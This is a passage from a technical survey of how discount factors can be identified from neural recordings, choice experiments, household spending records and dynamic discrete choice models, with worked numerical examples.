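These findings make it more plausible that animals discount, since they identify a possible mechanism, but they don't decide between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. An observer who knows every neuron's discount factor still has to know how much each neuron influences a choice. The animal may come very close to maximising its reward rate if the far-sighted neurons dominate, but it will take the smaller reward if the shortsighted ones do. The mixture of discount factors 0.5 and 0.9 gives a reward five seconds away a weight of 0.31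 if both groups of neurons have equal influence, but 0.53 if the far-sighted neurons have 90% of the influence.

Similar problems arise in interpreting neurons that seem to encode discounted value directly, like those in the monkeys' caudate nucleus. A neuron whose activity follows r/(1 + kt) could encode the reward's value discounted by a preference for earlier food, or the immediate reward that would give the same reward rate. If the pause between trials is always T, these two quantities are equal when k = 1/T.

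Stimulating a neural circuit gives a discount factor without using choices. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* stimulated neurons that send signals to dopamine neurons and measured a response with a positive and a negative part. The ratio of the areas of the two parts determines the discount factor in the temporal-difference equation. But this is a factor per step, so the impatience it implies depends on how long a step lasts, as with the limits on savers' discount factors.

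The timescale may not be a fixed property of the neurons either. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) links gradual rises in dopamine in mice to the timescale of the environment. If neurons adjust their discounting to the spacing of rewards, steep discounting in a fast-paced experiment could be part of how the brain maximises its reward rate.

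An experiment could test this by recording from the same neurons while lengthening the pause between trials. If each neuron kept its discount factor but the animal became more patient, the change would have to come from how the brain combines the neurons' signals or counts later opportunities. If the discount factors rose with the pause, the neurons would be adapting to the environment, and the factors measured in any one task would not reflect a fixed time preference.

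## Human choice experiments and spending records

People, unlike rats or pigeons, can answer questions about payments that are years away. They are usually asked to choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Their choice depends on how they discount and on how much more the larger payment is worth to them, and no number of such questions can fully separate the two.

### Why single payments cannot fix the discount factor

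In *Time Preference* (1982), Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein studied choices between single rewards, each with an amount and a date. They proved that if exponential discounting with one discount factor explains such choices, then any other factor between 0 and 1 explains them equally well.

The proof is short. Suppose a person ranks a reward x at delay t by δᵗu(x), where u(x) is positive. Raising every value to the same positive power p leaves the ranking unchanged, because a larger positive number also has a larger power. The new values are

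(δᵖ)ᵗ × u(x)ᵖ

which is exponential discounting again, with discount factor δᵖ and utility function uᵖ. As p varies, δᵖ takes every value between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose someone is indifferent between 100 now and 121 in two years. If utility is proportional to money, δ² = 100/121, so δ is 0.909. If utility is the square root of money, δ² = 10/11, so δ is 0.953. The table includes two utility functions between these two.

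| Utility of an amount x | Discount factor | Discount rate per year | Immediate payment worth as much as both payments together |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.909 | 0.095 | 200 |
| x to the power 0.9 | 0.918 | 0.086 | 216 |
| x to the power 0.75 | 0.931 | 0.071 | 252 |
| x to the power 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.048 | 400 |

Four people with these utility functions and discount factors would give the same answers to every question about single payments. They would all value 100 now the same as 110 in one year or 133.1 in three years. There was a similar ambiguity with organisms, where fertility and discounting could not be separated using only the split of resources between two ages.

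The last column shows how to tell them apart. Someone with square-root utility gets 10 units of utility from 100 now and another 10 from 121 in two years, so they would need an immediate payment of 400 to get the same 20 units. Fishburn and Rubinstein's proof does not extend to several payments, because the power of a sum is not the sum of the powers.

The ambiguity also makes it risky to compare people by their discount factors, because someone with a higher discount factor can save less than someone with a lower one. Suppose two people each have a fixed sum to spend over two years and earn no interest. One has utility proportional to spending and a discount factor of 0.95, and spends everything in the first year. The other has square-root utility and a discount factor of 0.8, and spends 61% in the first year.

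### What single payments can rule out

Choices between single payments can show that discounting is not exponential even when the utility function is unknown, because raising the hyperbola 1/(1+kt) to a power never produces an exponential function.

Dziewulski (2014), in *Revealed time-preference*, gives tests that need only a finite number of choices and no assumed utility function. They work by combining choices so that the unknown utilities cancel. Suppose someone takes 100 now over 110 in one year, but 110 in twelve years over 100 in ten. If the person discounted exponentially, multiplying the values of the two chosen payments would give at least as much as multiplying the values of the two rejected ones:

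u(100) × δ¹²u(110) ≥ δu(110) × δ¹⁰u(100)

The utilities cancel and leave δ¹² ≥ δ¹¹, which is impossible for an impatient person. No exponential discounter could make both choices, whatever their utility function.

Four choices from one of Dziewulski's examples rule out much more. A person takes 5 after three periods over 15 after four, 15 after two over 10 after one, 15 after one over 25 after three, and 25 after four over 20 after two. Under separability, the discount weight on a payment depends only on its delay and not on its amount, so each choice implies that the chosen payment's utility u times its weight is at least as large as the rejected payment's. Each delay from one to four appears once among the chosen payments and once among the rejected ones, so multiplying the four inequalities cancels the weights, whatever their sizes. This leaves u(5) × u(15) ≥ u(10) × u(20), which can't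 be true if more money is better. The choices therefore contradict separability.

Ericson and Noor (2015), in *Delay Functions as the Foundation of Time Preference*, tested separability on a representative sample of Americans by asking how long people would wait instead of how much they would want. Suppose someone is indifferent between 50 dollars now and 100 dollars in five years. If the 50 dollars is delayed by a year, an exponential discounter will wait up to six years for the 100 dollars, while a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 will wait up to seven. Because the amounts stay the same, the experimenter doesn't need to know how much more people value 100 dollars than 50.

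When Ericson and Noor assumed separability, more than half of the people they analysed looked like exponential discounters. But when they compared delays for different amounts, they rejected separability for 68% of the people analysed. These people discounted larger rewards less steeply. An estimate from 50-dollar choices may therefore be of little use for predicting how someone would save for retirement.

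### Measuring utility from risky choices

Steffen Andersen, Glenn Harrison and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity in 2008 by measuring utility separately. They had Danish adults choose between lotteries and between payments on different dates, then fitted one utility function to both sets of choices. For example, if someone is indifferent between 100 for certain and a coin toss for 400 or nothing, expected-utility theory implies that 400 is worth twice as much to them as 100. This fits square-root utility, so an observer would choose 0.953 rather than 0.909 as the discount factor in the earlier example.

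Andersen and colleagues estimated a discount rate of 25% a year when they assumed that utility was proportional to money, and about 10% when they dropped that assumption.

But people may dislike a gamble for reasons unrelated to how much they value extra money. Someone with utility proportional to money would also value the coin toss at 100 if they treated a 50% chance as 25%. Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues point out in *Measuring Discounting without Measuring Utility* (2016) that people often violate expected-utility theory. They also note that Samuelson warned in 1937 that utility measured from choices over time might differ from other kinds of utility.

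Cheung reports that the two kinds of utility differ. In risky choices, the value of extra money falls quickly as the amount grows, whereas in choices over time, utility is close to proportional to money. If utility over time were x to the power 0.9 and the experimenter used the square root from risky choices, the estimated discount rate in the example would be 4.8% instead of 8.6%.

Ericson and Noor describe a method by Susan Laury, Melayne McInnes and Todd Swarthout that avoids measuring the whole utility function by varying the probability of a payment instead of its amount. If someone is indifferent between an 80% chance of 100 now and a certain 100 in a year, the utility of 100 cancels and the weight on next year is 0.8. The experimenter still has to assume that people treat an 80% chance as 80%, or know how they distort it.

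### Splitting a budget between dates

James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger (2012) measured utility from choices over time. They let people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date, and varied the interest on money left until the later date.

Suppose each unit given up now buys R units next year, and utility is xᵃ. The best ratio of later to earlier money is

(δR)^(1/(1 − a))

For any utility function with diminishing returns, the person splits the money equally when R = 1/δ, because a little extra money is then equally useful on both dates. How strongly the split responds to R reveals the curvature of utility, as the response to the cost of later reproduction did in the life-history models. The table shows the ratio of later to earlier money for someone with a discount factor of 0.909.

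| Units next year for each unit given up now | Square-root utility | Utility x to the power 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.19 | 2.39 |

If utility is almost proportional to money, a person will put nearly everything on one date and switch abruptly to the other when R passes 1/δ. An experimenter who offers only R = 1 and R = 1.2 then learns little more than that δ lies between 0.83 and 1. Attema and colleagues also consider such experiments complex, and warn that estimates of utility and discounting can be hard to separate statistically. The small stakes are another concern. Blow, Browning and Crawford (2021), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, note that participants allocated 100 tokens worth 10 to 20 cents each.

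### Cancelling utility out

Attema and colleagues designed choices that let them measure discounting without knowing the utility function. Suppose you are indifferent between an extra 10 dollars a week in weeks 1 to 30 and an extra 10 dollars a week in weeks 31 to 65. Each extra payment adds the same utility, so the total weight you give the first 30 weeks must equal the total weight you give the next 35.

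To see why the utility function doesn't matter, write C(A) for the total weight on a set of weeks A, and suppose the person receives α in those weeks and a smaller amount β in all others. (Here β is money, not the quasi-hyperbolic penalty.) The value of the whole stream is

C(A) × (u(α) − u(β)) + C(all weeks) × u(β)

Paying α in a different set of weeks, B, replaces C(A) with C(B) and changes nothing else. So if α is worth more than β, the person is indifferent between A and B exactly when C(A) = C(B).

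The experimenter starts with a year and finds the week that divides it into two equally valuable parts. Dividing those parts in the same way gives more points on the discount function. Attema and colleagues needed only five questions for this method, while the method they compared it with required seven questions about delayed payments and 20 about risky ones.

The experiment tested both methods on 104 students in Rotterdam and excluded seven for erratic answers. At least two of the seven had ignored all future payments because they had no bank account. Both methods gave a discount rate of 35% a year, although one of three measures of impatience was significantly higher with the utility-based method.

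The 35% figure is imprecise because moving the halfway point by one week changes the implied rate by about 15 percentage points. A person who does not discount would divide the year at 26 weeks. The students' average was 24.5 weeks, which by itself implies a constant rate of about 24%. Their median was 25.5 weeks, which implies about 8%, but the questions used whole weeks, so this was as close to 26 as an answer could be. Questions covering several years would give a more precise rate.

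The method also assumes that payments in some weeks don't affect how much people value payments in others. This assumption would fail if people grew used to a higher income. Attema and colleagues tested it by measuring the middle of the year in two ways. The difference between the two answers was statistically significant, but the answers were identical for 54 of the 97 students and within a week of each other for 80.

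Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting health and money*, used the same method in a representative French sample. The median discount rates were 6.5% a year for money and 2.2% for health. They argue that measuring discounting without measuring utility solves the puzzle of unrealistically high rates. Yet the Rotterdam students had a rate of 35% under both this method and the traditional one, so the choice of method can't be the whole explanation.

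### Money that people can save or borrow

The French result for money may instead reflect market interest rates. Frederick and colleagues argued that people who can borrow and lend should compare payments at the market rate. If the participants did this, we would expect their median to be close to market rates. People can't borrow or lend years of health, so the lower rate for health is better evidence about their preferences.

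This objection also applies to methods that remove the utility function, such as that of Attema and colleagues. In their method, a person who can borrow and lend freely at 6% will still treat equal present values as equally good. When splitting a budget, the same person will put everything on the later date if the experimenter pays more than 6%, and everything on the earlier date otherwise. An observer would conclude that utility is proportional to money, even if the person's enjoyment of consumption rises much more slowly.

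Other evidence suggests that people don't fully connect experimental payments with their bank accounts. Ericson and Noor report that Andersen and colleagues estimated how far people spread their payments over time and found that they spent the money when they received it. Ericson and Noor's own results also suggest this. If everyone could borrow and lend at a single interest rate, 50 dollars and 100 dollars would lose value at the same rate and choices would look separable, but most people's choices didn't. However, a fixed inconvenience of collecting a later payment could also make people discount small amounts more steeply.

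Experiments can avoid using money. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger asked people to allocate unpleasant work between dates. Blow and colleagues report that this study found present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards or for avoiding immediate costs, in choices about effort but not in choices about small sums of money. This is what we would expect if the objection is right, because people can borrow money but not effort. *Time for Tea*, by Abdellaoui, Kemel and colleagues, measured discount rates in India for drinking tea as well as for money, without making assumptions about the shape of utility.

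### Who actually changes their mind

In a typical experiment on present bias, participants answer all the questions in one session, so their answers can't show an actual preference reversal. Yoram Halevy (2015) therefore asked his participants again later.

His design separates stationarity (the same choice today whether both payments are near or far away), time invariance (the same answer whenever someone asks the question) and time consistency (the same choice in advance and when the date arrives). Any two of these properties imply the third. The table shows which payment a person might choose when offered either 100 dollars or 120 dollars a week later.

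| Asked today, 100 available now | Asked today, 100 available in a year | Asked in a year, 100 available then | Properties that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 100 | 120 | 100 | Stationarity and consistency |
| 100 | 120 | 120 | Stationarity and invariance |
| 100 | 100 | 120 | Invariance and consistency |

A single session can reveal only what is in the first two columns. These columns are identical in the second and third rows, but only the person in the second row changes their mind. The person in the third row might need cash this week and expect not to need it next year. The person in the fourth row makes choices that look exponential on the first day but still changes their mind later, perhaps because they have become richer.

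Halevy found that at least half of his participants were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of these made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent participants also made stationary choices. If exactly 50 of 100 people are consistent, a single session would identify about 38 as likely to change their minds because their choices are not stationary. About 13 of these people would not change their minds, and the session would miss 25 others who would.

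One drawback of repeating the question is that some participants fail to return, as Cheung notes. The experimenter also has to make immediate and delayed payments equally reliable and easy to collect, or the experiment will exaggerate present bias.

### Testing exponential discounting from spending

Spending records come from real purchases rather than the artificial setting of an experiment. They show what households bought, when and at what prices, but not what they had planned to buy. Martin Browning showed in 1989 how to test such records for exponential discounting without assuming a formula for utility.

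Suppose a household buys a single good, there is no inflation, and the interest rate is 5%. A unit of consumption next year costs 1/1.05 = 0.952 units this year. If the household chooses to consume more next year than this year, its discount factor must be at least 0.952, and if it chooses less, at most 0.952. Both conclusions require only that each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the last.

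Changes in the interest rate narrow the range of discount factors consistent with a household's spending. If its consumption rises when the rate is 5% and falls when the rate is 3%, its discount factor is between 0.952 and 0.971. No exponential discounter could produce the opposite pattern, because it would require a discount factor of at least 0.971 and at most 0.952.

Real households buy many goods, so the observer compares whole baskets. Suppose a household buys a modest basket in one month and a better one in the next. After adjusting for interest, the better basket costs 4 euros more than the modest one in the first month and 3 euros more in the second. The household therefore decided that the improvement was not worth 4 euros in the first month but was worth 3 euros in the second, even after discounting by one month. This means the monthly discount factor is at least 3/4. If the household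 had bought the better basket first and the modest one second at the same prices, the factor would be at most 3/4.

*Robust Inference on Discount Factors* (Gauthier, 2021) gives a general formula for these bounds and shows that comparing months in pairs can miss a contradiction. In its three-period example, comparing the periods in pairs rules out every discount factor except 1, and comparing all three together rules out 1 as well.

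### Bounds from grocery purchases

Gauthier applied the test to the grocery purchases of 494 American households between 1991 and 1993. The records covered 375 goods, and he grouped the purchases into four-week periods. No household fitted exponential discounting exactly. The closest household behaved as though it wasted about 4% of its spending on choices that broke the model, and the average household about 20%. Nearly four-fifths of the average departure came from inconsistency over time rather than from inconsistent choices among goods within a period.

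The records contain shelf prices and some shoppers used coupons, so the data can't be expected to fit the model exactly. Gauthier allowed for errors in prices and for apparent waste of up to 15%. With these allowances, 144 households fitted the model. *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency* (Gauthier, 2025) develops this way of measuring how far behaviour departs from exponential discounting.

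The bounds for these 144 households are fairly narrow but surprisingly low. Their averages within groups by income, education, age or family size lie between annual discount factors of roughly 0.16 and 0.24. Across households, the bounds range from about 0.15 to 0.30. They widen if the observer allows larger errors in prices.

A discount factor of 0.2 would mean that a household wanted a return of 400% a year to postpone consumption. Gauthier points out that an earlier study of yogurt purchases also found a low factor, equivalent to 0.35 a year. But purchases can differ from consumption, because a household may buy several boxes of cereal in a sale and eat them over the following months. Gauthier expected four-week periods to reduce this problem, but they can't remove it for goods that keep longer, such as coffee and sugar. The narrow range of estimates assumes that the model is correct,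 so it doesn't include uncertainty about the model.

Even the bounds require strong assumptions. The household must know its future income and prices, and be able to borrow and save at an interest rate that the observer also knows. Blow and colleagues explain that, without these assumptions, exponential discounting could fit any change in total spending over time. A sudden fall in spending could follow bad news about income, and a gradual rise could reflect an inability to borrow earlier. Studies of repeated discrete decisions often model such uncertainty explicitly, which requires different assumptions.

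### Tests for quasi-hyperbolic households

Blow and colleagues extended Browning's approach to cover quasi-hyperbolic discounting. They used quarterly spending records from 3,134 Spanish couples between 1985 and 1997, following each couple for up to two years. To make good foresight more plausible, they chose couples in which the husband had a steady full-time job and the wife was outside the labour force.

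A quasi-hyperbolic household discounts the next quarter by both δ and an extra penalty β. Consumption that rises despite this penalty still gives a lower bound on δ, but falling consumption gives no upper bound, because a low β could account for the fall even if δ were 1.

This makes the test much easier to pass. With a single good, a household fails only if its consumption rises when the interest-adjusted price has not fallen. If there is no inflation and the interest rate is positive, every consumption path passes.

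With many goods, the household must also have stable tastes within each quarter. For instance, if it buys one basket when it could afford a second, it must not later buy the second when the first is cheaper. Blow and colleagues calculated how often random spending would pass each test and subtracted that rate from the share of households that passed. The last column of the table is derived from their figures.

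| Test | Households that pass | Random spending that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stable tastes within quarters | 93.7% | 92.8% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic discounting | 44.5% | 37.0% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, with restrictions on utility | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Exponential discounting | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Blow and colleagues conclude that the quasi-hyperbolic model explains behaviour significantly better than the exponential one, even after allowing for its greater flexibility. This is correct, but the advantage is small in absolute terms. A pass rate of 44.5% would require only about 12% of households to follow the quasi-hyperbolic model exactly if the rest spent at random.

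Differences between partners in a couple could also explain the result. If two partners each discount exponentially but at different rates, their joint spending can look time-inconsistent, just as a mixture of neurons with different discount factors can produce a hyperbolic discount curve. The test also can't distinguish households that foresee their changes of mind from those that don't.

For the households that passed, the mean estimate of δ was 0.957 per quarter, averaged over intervals that always extend up to 1. If 0.957 is the middle of a typical interval, that interval runs from about 0.91 to 1 per quarter, or about 0.70 to 1 per year. The mean β of 0.836 is an average of upper bounds, so most households' β could be much lower.

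Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, found a further problem with the test, which allows any value between 0 and 1 for the share of extra wealth that a household would spend in each quarter. A household's utility function and discounting determine this share, so some spending passes the test although no quasi-hyperbolic household would choose it.

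Suppose a household consumes the same amount in each of the last three periods of its life, while interest-adjusted prices are 105, 100 and 80. It passes the test if it would spend at most 24% of any extra wealth in the middle period. But a household that chooses equal consumption in the last two periods would also use extra wealth to raise consumption equally in both. One more unit in each period costs 100 + 80 = 180, so it would spend 100/180, or 56%, in the middle period. Explaining its behaviour would then require a δ of 1.14, which the model does not allow.

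The 44.5% pass rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of households that fit the model. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also prove that the bounds can include values that the full quasi-hyperbolic model rules out. For some spending patterns, the full model allows only one value of δ, which is below 1, but the method of Blow and colleagues still allows δ = 1. Browning's test for exponential discounting does not have this problem, because any set of purchases that passes it could have come from an exponential discounter.

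## Field records of repeated decisions

Some field records show which of a few options someone chose each time they faced a decision, such as whether a bus company replaced an engine or whether a farmer planted corn. Economists usually analyse these records with dynamic discrete choice models, which assume that people know the probabilities of future events but not which events will occur. The standard example is John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses and decided when to replace their engines. A new engine costs money now but makes later breakdowns less likely, so the timing of replacements should depend on how heavily Zurcher discounted the future.

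### A machine that wears out

Suppose a manager has a machine that is either good or worn, and each period the manager can keep it or replace it. If the manager keeps a good machine, it has a 50% chance of being worn next period. A worn machine stays worn until the manager replaces it. Replacing a machine guarantees a good one next period.

Each option has a present utility that depends on the state of the machine. It also has a random shock that the manager sees and the observer doesn't, such as a rush order that makes this a bad week to stop production. Without these shocks, the manager would always make the same choice in the same state. Before the shocks, the value of an option is

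v = present utility + δ × average of V over next period's states

where V is the expected value of facing the choice in a given state. The manager takes the option with the higher total of value and shock.

The usual assumption is that the shocks are independent and follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. This gives logit choice probabilities, for which

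ln(chance of keeping / chance of replacing) = v(keep) − v(replace)

The left side is called the log odds. The same assumption implies that V equals v(replace) − ln(chance of replacing), so having a choice is worth most, compared with having to replace, in states where the manager rarely replaces.

### Why every discount factor fits

Suppose the manager keeps good machines 90% of the time and worn ones 50% of the time. The log odds of keeping are 2.197 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one. The surplus, defined as −ln(chance of replacing), is 2.303 for a good machine and 0.693 for a worn one.

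Choices depend only on differences in utility, so the observer sets the present utility of replacement to zero in both states. Replacement leads to a good machine either way, so its value is also the same in both states and cancels out. The log odds of keeping therefore equal the present utility of keeping plus δ times the difference between next period's expected surplus after keeping and after replacing, with the latter subtracted from the former.

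Keeping a good machine gives an expected surplus of 1.498 next period, which is 0.805 less than replacing it. Keeping a worn machine gives 0.693, which is 1.609 less than replacing it. The present utilities of keeping must therefore be 2.197 + 0.805δ for a good machine and 1.609δ for a worn one.

| State of the machine | Chance of keeping it | Utility of keeping if δ = 0 | Utility of keeping if δ = 0.5 | Utility of keeping if δ = 0.9 |
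|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 2.20 | 2.60 | 2.92 |
| Worn | 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 1.45 |

Two managers with different discount factors δ can produce identical replacement records, however long an observer watches. One with δ = 0 cares only about the current period, finds running a worn machine just as unattractive as paying for a new one, and so replaces it half the time. The other, with δ = 0.9, would much rather run the worn machine this period, but also replaces it half the time for the sake of later periods.

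The calculation works for any number of states and options. It starts with any δ that is at least 0 and less than 1, and sets the utility of one reference option to zero. The observed probabilities give the surplus in every state, and linear equations with exactly one solution then give the value of the reference option. Adding the log odds gives the values of the other options, and subtracting the discounted future value leaves their present utilities. Someone with this δ and these utilities would choose each option exactly as often as the person in the data. Rust published a version of this result in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published another in 2002.

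Abbring and Daljord (2020) point out in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* that a dynamic discrete choice model without further restrictions fits any choice data. Researchers therefore usually choose a discount factor in advance. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) report in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate it often find lower values.

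The choice of δ affects the model's predictions. Suppose a new kind of machine has only a 25% chance of wearing out each period. A manager with δ = 0 would still replace worn machines 50% of the time. With δ = 0.9, the manager would replace them 59% of the time, because a good machine now lasts longer.

### What an exclusion restriction adds

An observer can use this difference in predictions to find δ. Suppose the company already owns both standard and durable machines, always replaces a machine with one of the same kind, and finds the two kinds equally good to run when they are in the same state. Durability then changes the manager's prospects but not present utility, which provides an exclusion restriction.

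The observer sees the manager replace 59.2% of worn durable machines and 7.8% of good ones. By the same calculation as before, the present utility of keeping a worn durable machine is −0.373 + 2.024δ. This must equal the utility of keeping a worn standard machine, 1.609δ, so δ is 0.373/0.415, or 0.90. As a check, the utilities of keeping good machines, 2.466 + 0.506δ for durable and 2.197 + 0.805δ for standard, are also equal at δ = 0.90. If the two answers had differed, at least one assumption would have been wrong.

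The manager also has to know that the two kinds wear out at different rates. Otherwise, the manager would keep equal shares of good machines of both kinds, and the observer would conclude from those machines that δ was zero.

Durability plays a similar role here to the cost of later reproduction in organisms. Present utility can have any shape as long as durability doesn't affect it.

### Why there can be several answers

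In the machine example, δ appears in a simple linear equation. The general equation is more complicated because δ determines both how much the manager cares about next period and how much next period is worth, which depends on later periods too.

Let k be an option with the same present utility in states x₁ and x₂, and let K be the reference option. Abbring and Daljord's moment condition, the equation that the true discount factor must satisfy, is then

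ln(pₖ(x₁)/p_K(x₁)) − ln(pₖ(x₂)/p_K(x₂)) = δ[Qₖ(x₁) − Q_K(x₁) − Qₖ(x₂) + Q_K(x₂)][I − δQ_K]⁻¹m

where p is a choice probability, Qₖ(x) lists the chances of each state next period after choosing k in state x, and Q_K without a state is the table of these chances for the reference option. I is the identity matrix and m lists the surplus in each state. The left side is the difference in behaviour between the two states. The right side is the weight on next period multiplied by the difference that choosing k makes to the future in the two states. Writing out the inverse gives

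difference in log odds = δ(d₁ + δd₂ + δ²d₃ + …)

where d₁ is the difference in expected surplus one period ahead, d₂ is the difference two periods ahead if the person chooses the reference option next period, and so on. The observer can calculate all of these from the data, so δ is the only unknown.

The equation can have more than one solution when the later terms have the opposite sign to the first. In an example with three states, Abbring and Daljord find that discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both explain a difference in log odds of 0.040. This difference equals the discount factor times the difference in future value, so it is the same whether the person cares little about a future difference worth 0.118 or a lot about one worth 0.042. The future difference is smaller with the higher factor because later effects offset most of the first one.

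Abbring and Daljord prove that the equation has finitely many solutions if the observer can rule out values arbitrarily close to 1 and either behaviour differs between the two states or d₁ is non-zero. The equation may also have no solution between 0 and 1, in which case the data are inconsistent with the restriction or another part of the model.

A second exclusion restriction can remove the false solutions. In another example, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 and the other allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. But with sampling error from a finite dataset, the first restriction gives 0.16 and 0.91 and the second gives 0.25 and 0.68. An observer looking for the closest match between the two would choose a value around 0.2, far from the true 0.90. Reporting a set of plausible values is safer.

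### Stopping and renewal

The machine example has only one solution because replacing the machine next period leads to a good machine the period after, whether the manager keeps or replaces it today. Today's choice therefore has no effect beyond next period if replacement follows, so d₂ and all later terms are zero. The equation is then linear in δ and has one solution as long as d₁ isn't zero.

The same is true when the reference option ends the problem, as when a firm leaves a market for good. Abbring and Daljord show that if the effect of today's choice takes two or three periods of the reference option to disappear, there are at most two or three solutions, respectively.

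The decision must also have lasting consequences. A firm that can enter and leave a market freely each period should be in the market whenever that period's profit is positive, so a firm with δ = 0.99 behaves like one with δ = 0. If entry is costly, a firm that cares about the future may stay through a bad period to avoid paying the entry cost again, so its behaviour depends on δ.

A single solution is reliable only if the restriction behind it holds. For Zurcher's buses, the restriction would be that an engine costs the same to run at two different mileages. Abbring and Daljord call this questionable because running costs probably rise with mileage.

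They also describe a more natural restriction in research on American drug insurance by Amy Finkelstein, Liran Einav and Paul Schrimpf. Patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs until their total for the year reached $2,510, then paid the full cost until it reached $5,726. A patient who ignores the future should cut back only after crossing the first threshold. A forward-looking patient close to it late in the year should cut back sooner. The exclusion restriction is that a given prescription is equally useful to a patient at two different spending totals below the threshold. This would fail if patients with higher totals were sicker, so the comparison is most convincing between patients with similar health.

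### The restriction on current values

Magnac and Thesmar had already shown in 2002 how to obtain a single discount factor using a different kind of restriction. They assumed that two states have the same "current value", which is the value of choosing option k now and the reference option next period, minus the value of choosing the reference option in both periods. After that, both plans continue with the best available choices.

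With this restriction, only the first term, d₁, remains on the right side of the equation, so there is at most one solution. For the data that allowed both 0.34 and 0.95, the solution is 0.31. The extra precision comes entirely from the restriction, and the data can't show which restriction is right because each can explain the choices.

The assumption of equal current values is hard to defend. The current value includes expected future utility as well as present utility, so a variable that changes a person's prospects will normally change the current value too. Abbring and Daljord note that applied papers often cite Magnac and Thesmar's theorem to support a restriction on present utility, but the theorem doesn't cover that restriction. One example is a study of housing that used a neighbourhood's past amenities to predict its future. Past amenities may well have no effect on present utility,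 but assuming this can leave more than one possible discount factor.

In renewal and stopping problems, the two restrictions coincide. The past no longer matters after replacement, so the second part of each plan is worth the same, and equal present utilities therefore imply equal current values.

### Choices as a deadline approaches

Time can be the excluded variable. A firm with several years left on a contract benefits from a repair for longer than one whose contract is about to end. If the present utility of a repair is the same at every date, differences in behaviour between dates must come from differences in its future benefits.

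*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) shows that data from three dates can be enough to identify the discount factor when a machine has two states, even if the observer never sees the end of the contract. In the paper's example, without repair, a good machine has a 25% chance of being worn next period and a worn machine has a 75% chance. Repair lowers both chances by 20 percentage points.

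| Date | Chance of repairing a good machine | Chance of repairing a worn machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.15% | 57.67% |
| 2 | 27.19% | 60.23% |
| 3 | 33.63% | 67.26% |

Comparing the first two dates removes present utility but leaves δ multiplied by an unknown change in the value of the future. Any discount factor would fit if that change had the right size. The third date helps because the same discount factor also links one change in future value to the next. Write z₁ and z₂ for the log odds of repair at the first and second dates, each minus the log odds at the following date. Write h for −ln(chance of not repairing) for a worn machine minus the same quantity for a good one. Then

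z₁ = δ[−0.20 × (h₂ − h₃) + 0.50 × z₂]

where −0.20 is the effect of repair on the chance of wear, and 0.50 is the difference between 75% and 25%. For a good machine, z₁ is −0.106 and the bracket is −0.132, so δ is 0.80. A worn machine gives the same answer.

This method fails if the firm behaves the same way at every date, because every discount factor then fits. It also assumes that any change in behaviour over time is due to changes in the firm's future prospects, so the observer would calculate the wrong δ if repairs were becoming cheaper. Even with a correct model, the method can need a great deal of data. In the more informative of the two settings that Liu and Lin simulated with four states, estimates of a true factor of 0.8 were typically off by about 0.055 with a million recorded histories.

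### Shape restrictions and Iowa crops

An observer without an excluded variable may still know enough about the shape of utility to narrow the range of δ. In the two-state example with standard machines, the utility of keeping a good machine exceeds that of keeping a worn one by 2.197 − 0.805δ. If the observer knew from maintenance accounts that this difference was at least 1.8 on the same scale, δ could be at most 0.49.

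Hao and colleagues develop this idea for properties that economic theory often implies, such as profits that rise with prices or costs that rise at an increasing rate. They apply it to farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. Rotating crops can lower this year's profit but improve next year's harvest, so the decision to plant corn again on the same field depends partly on discounting. Farmers rotate crops more regularly on some fields than on others, and Hao and colleagues allow each type of field its own discount factor.

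For fields where corn follows corn about 40% of the time, assuming only that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability puts δ between 0.681 and 0.848, or a discount rate between 16% and 38% a year. Any value outside this interval would imply that farmers sometimes gain less from a crop when it becomes more profitable. The whole interval is below the values most studies assume, but far above the discount factors of about 0.2 that Gauthier found for grocery purchases. A farmer who couldn't borrow, or who might lose the lease on the field, could also look impatient.

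Some researchers go further and assume a formula for utility, for example that running costs rise in proportion to mileage. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Analysis of the Discount Factor and Payoff Parameters*, show that the data then generally identify both the discount factor and the formula's parameters. However, the result depends on the assumed formula, which economic theory seldom provides. The weaker assumption about Iowa crops gives a less precise but more believable result.

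### The assumed distribution of shocks

All of these calculations convert choice probabilities into values by assuming that the shocks have a particular distribution. Replacing worn machines 59% of the time instead of 50% implies a difference in value of 0.373 only under the logit formula.

The observer could also reasonably assume that the shocks are normally distributed. Under that assumption, the observer would compare the standard and durable machines and estimate a discount factor of 1.02 from worn machines and 0.77 from good ones, instead of 0.90 from both. The difference would reveal a mistake, but an observer with records of only worn machines, or only good ones, could not detect it this way.

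In *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, Norets and Tang (2014) studied identification when the observer doesn't assume a particular distribution for the shocks. According to Abbring and Daljord's summary, the discount factor is then unidentified, since every value between 0 and 1 fits, even if the observer knows the formula for utility. The result assumes that shocks have a continuous distribution and that past shocks affect present ones only through the observed state. But the distribution can differ from state to state, so the observer can attribute any difference in behaviour to the shocks instead of to concern for the future.

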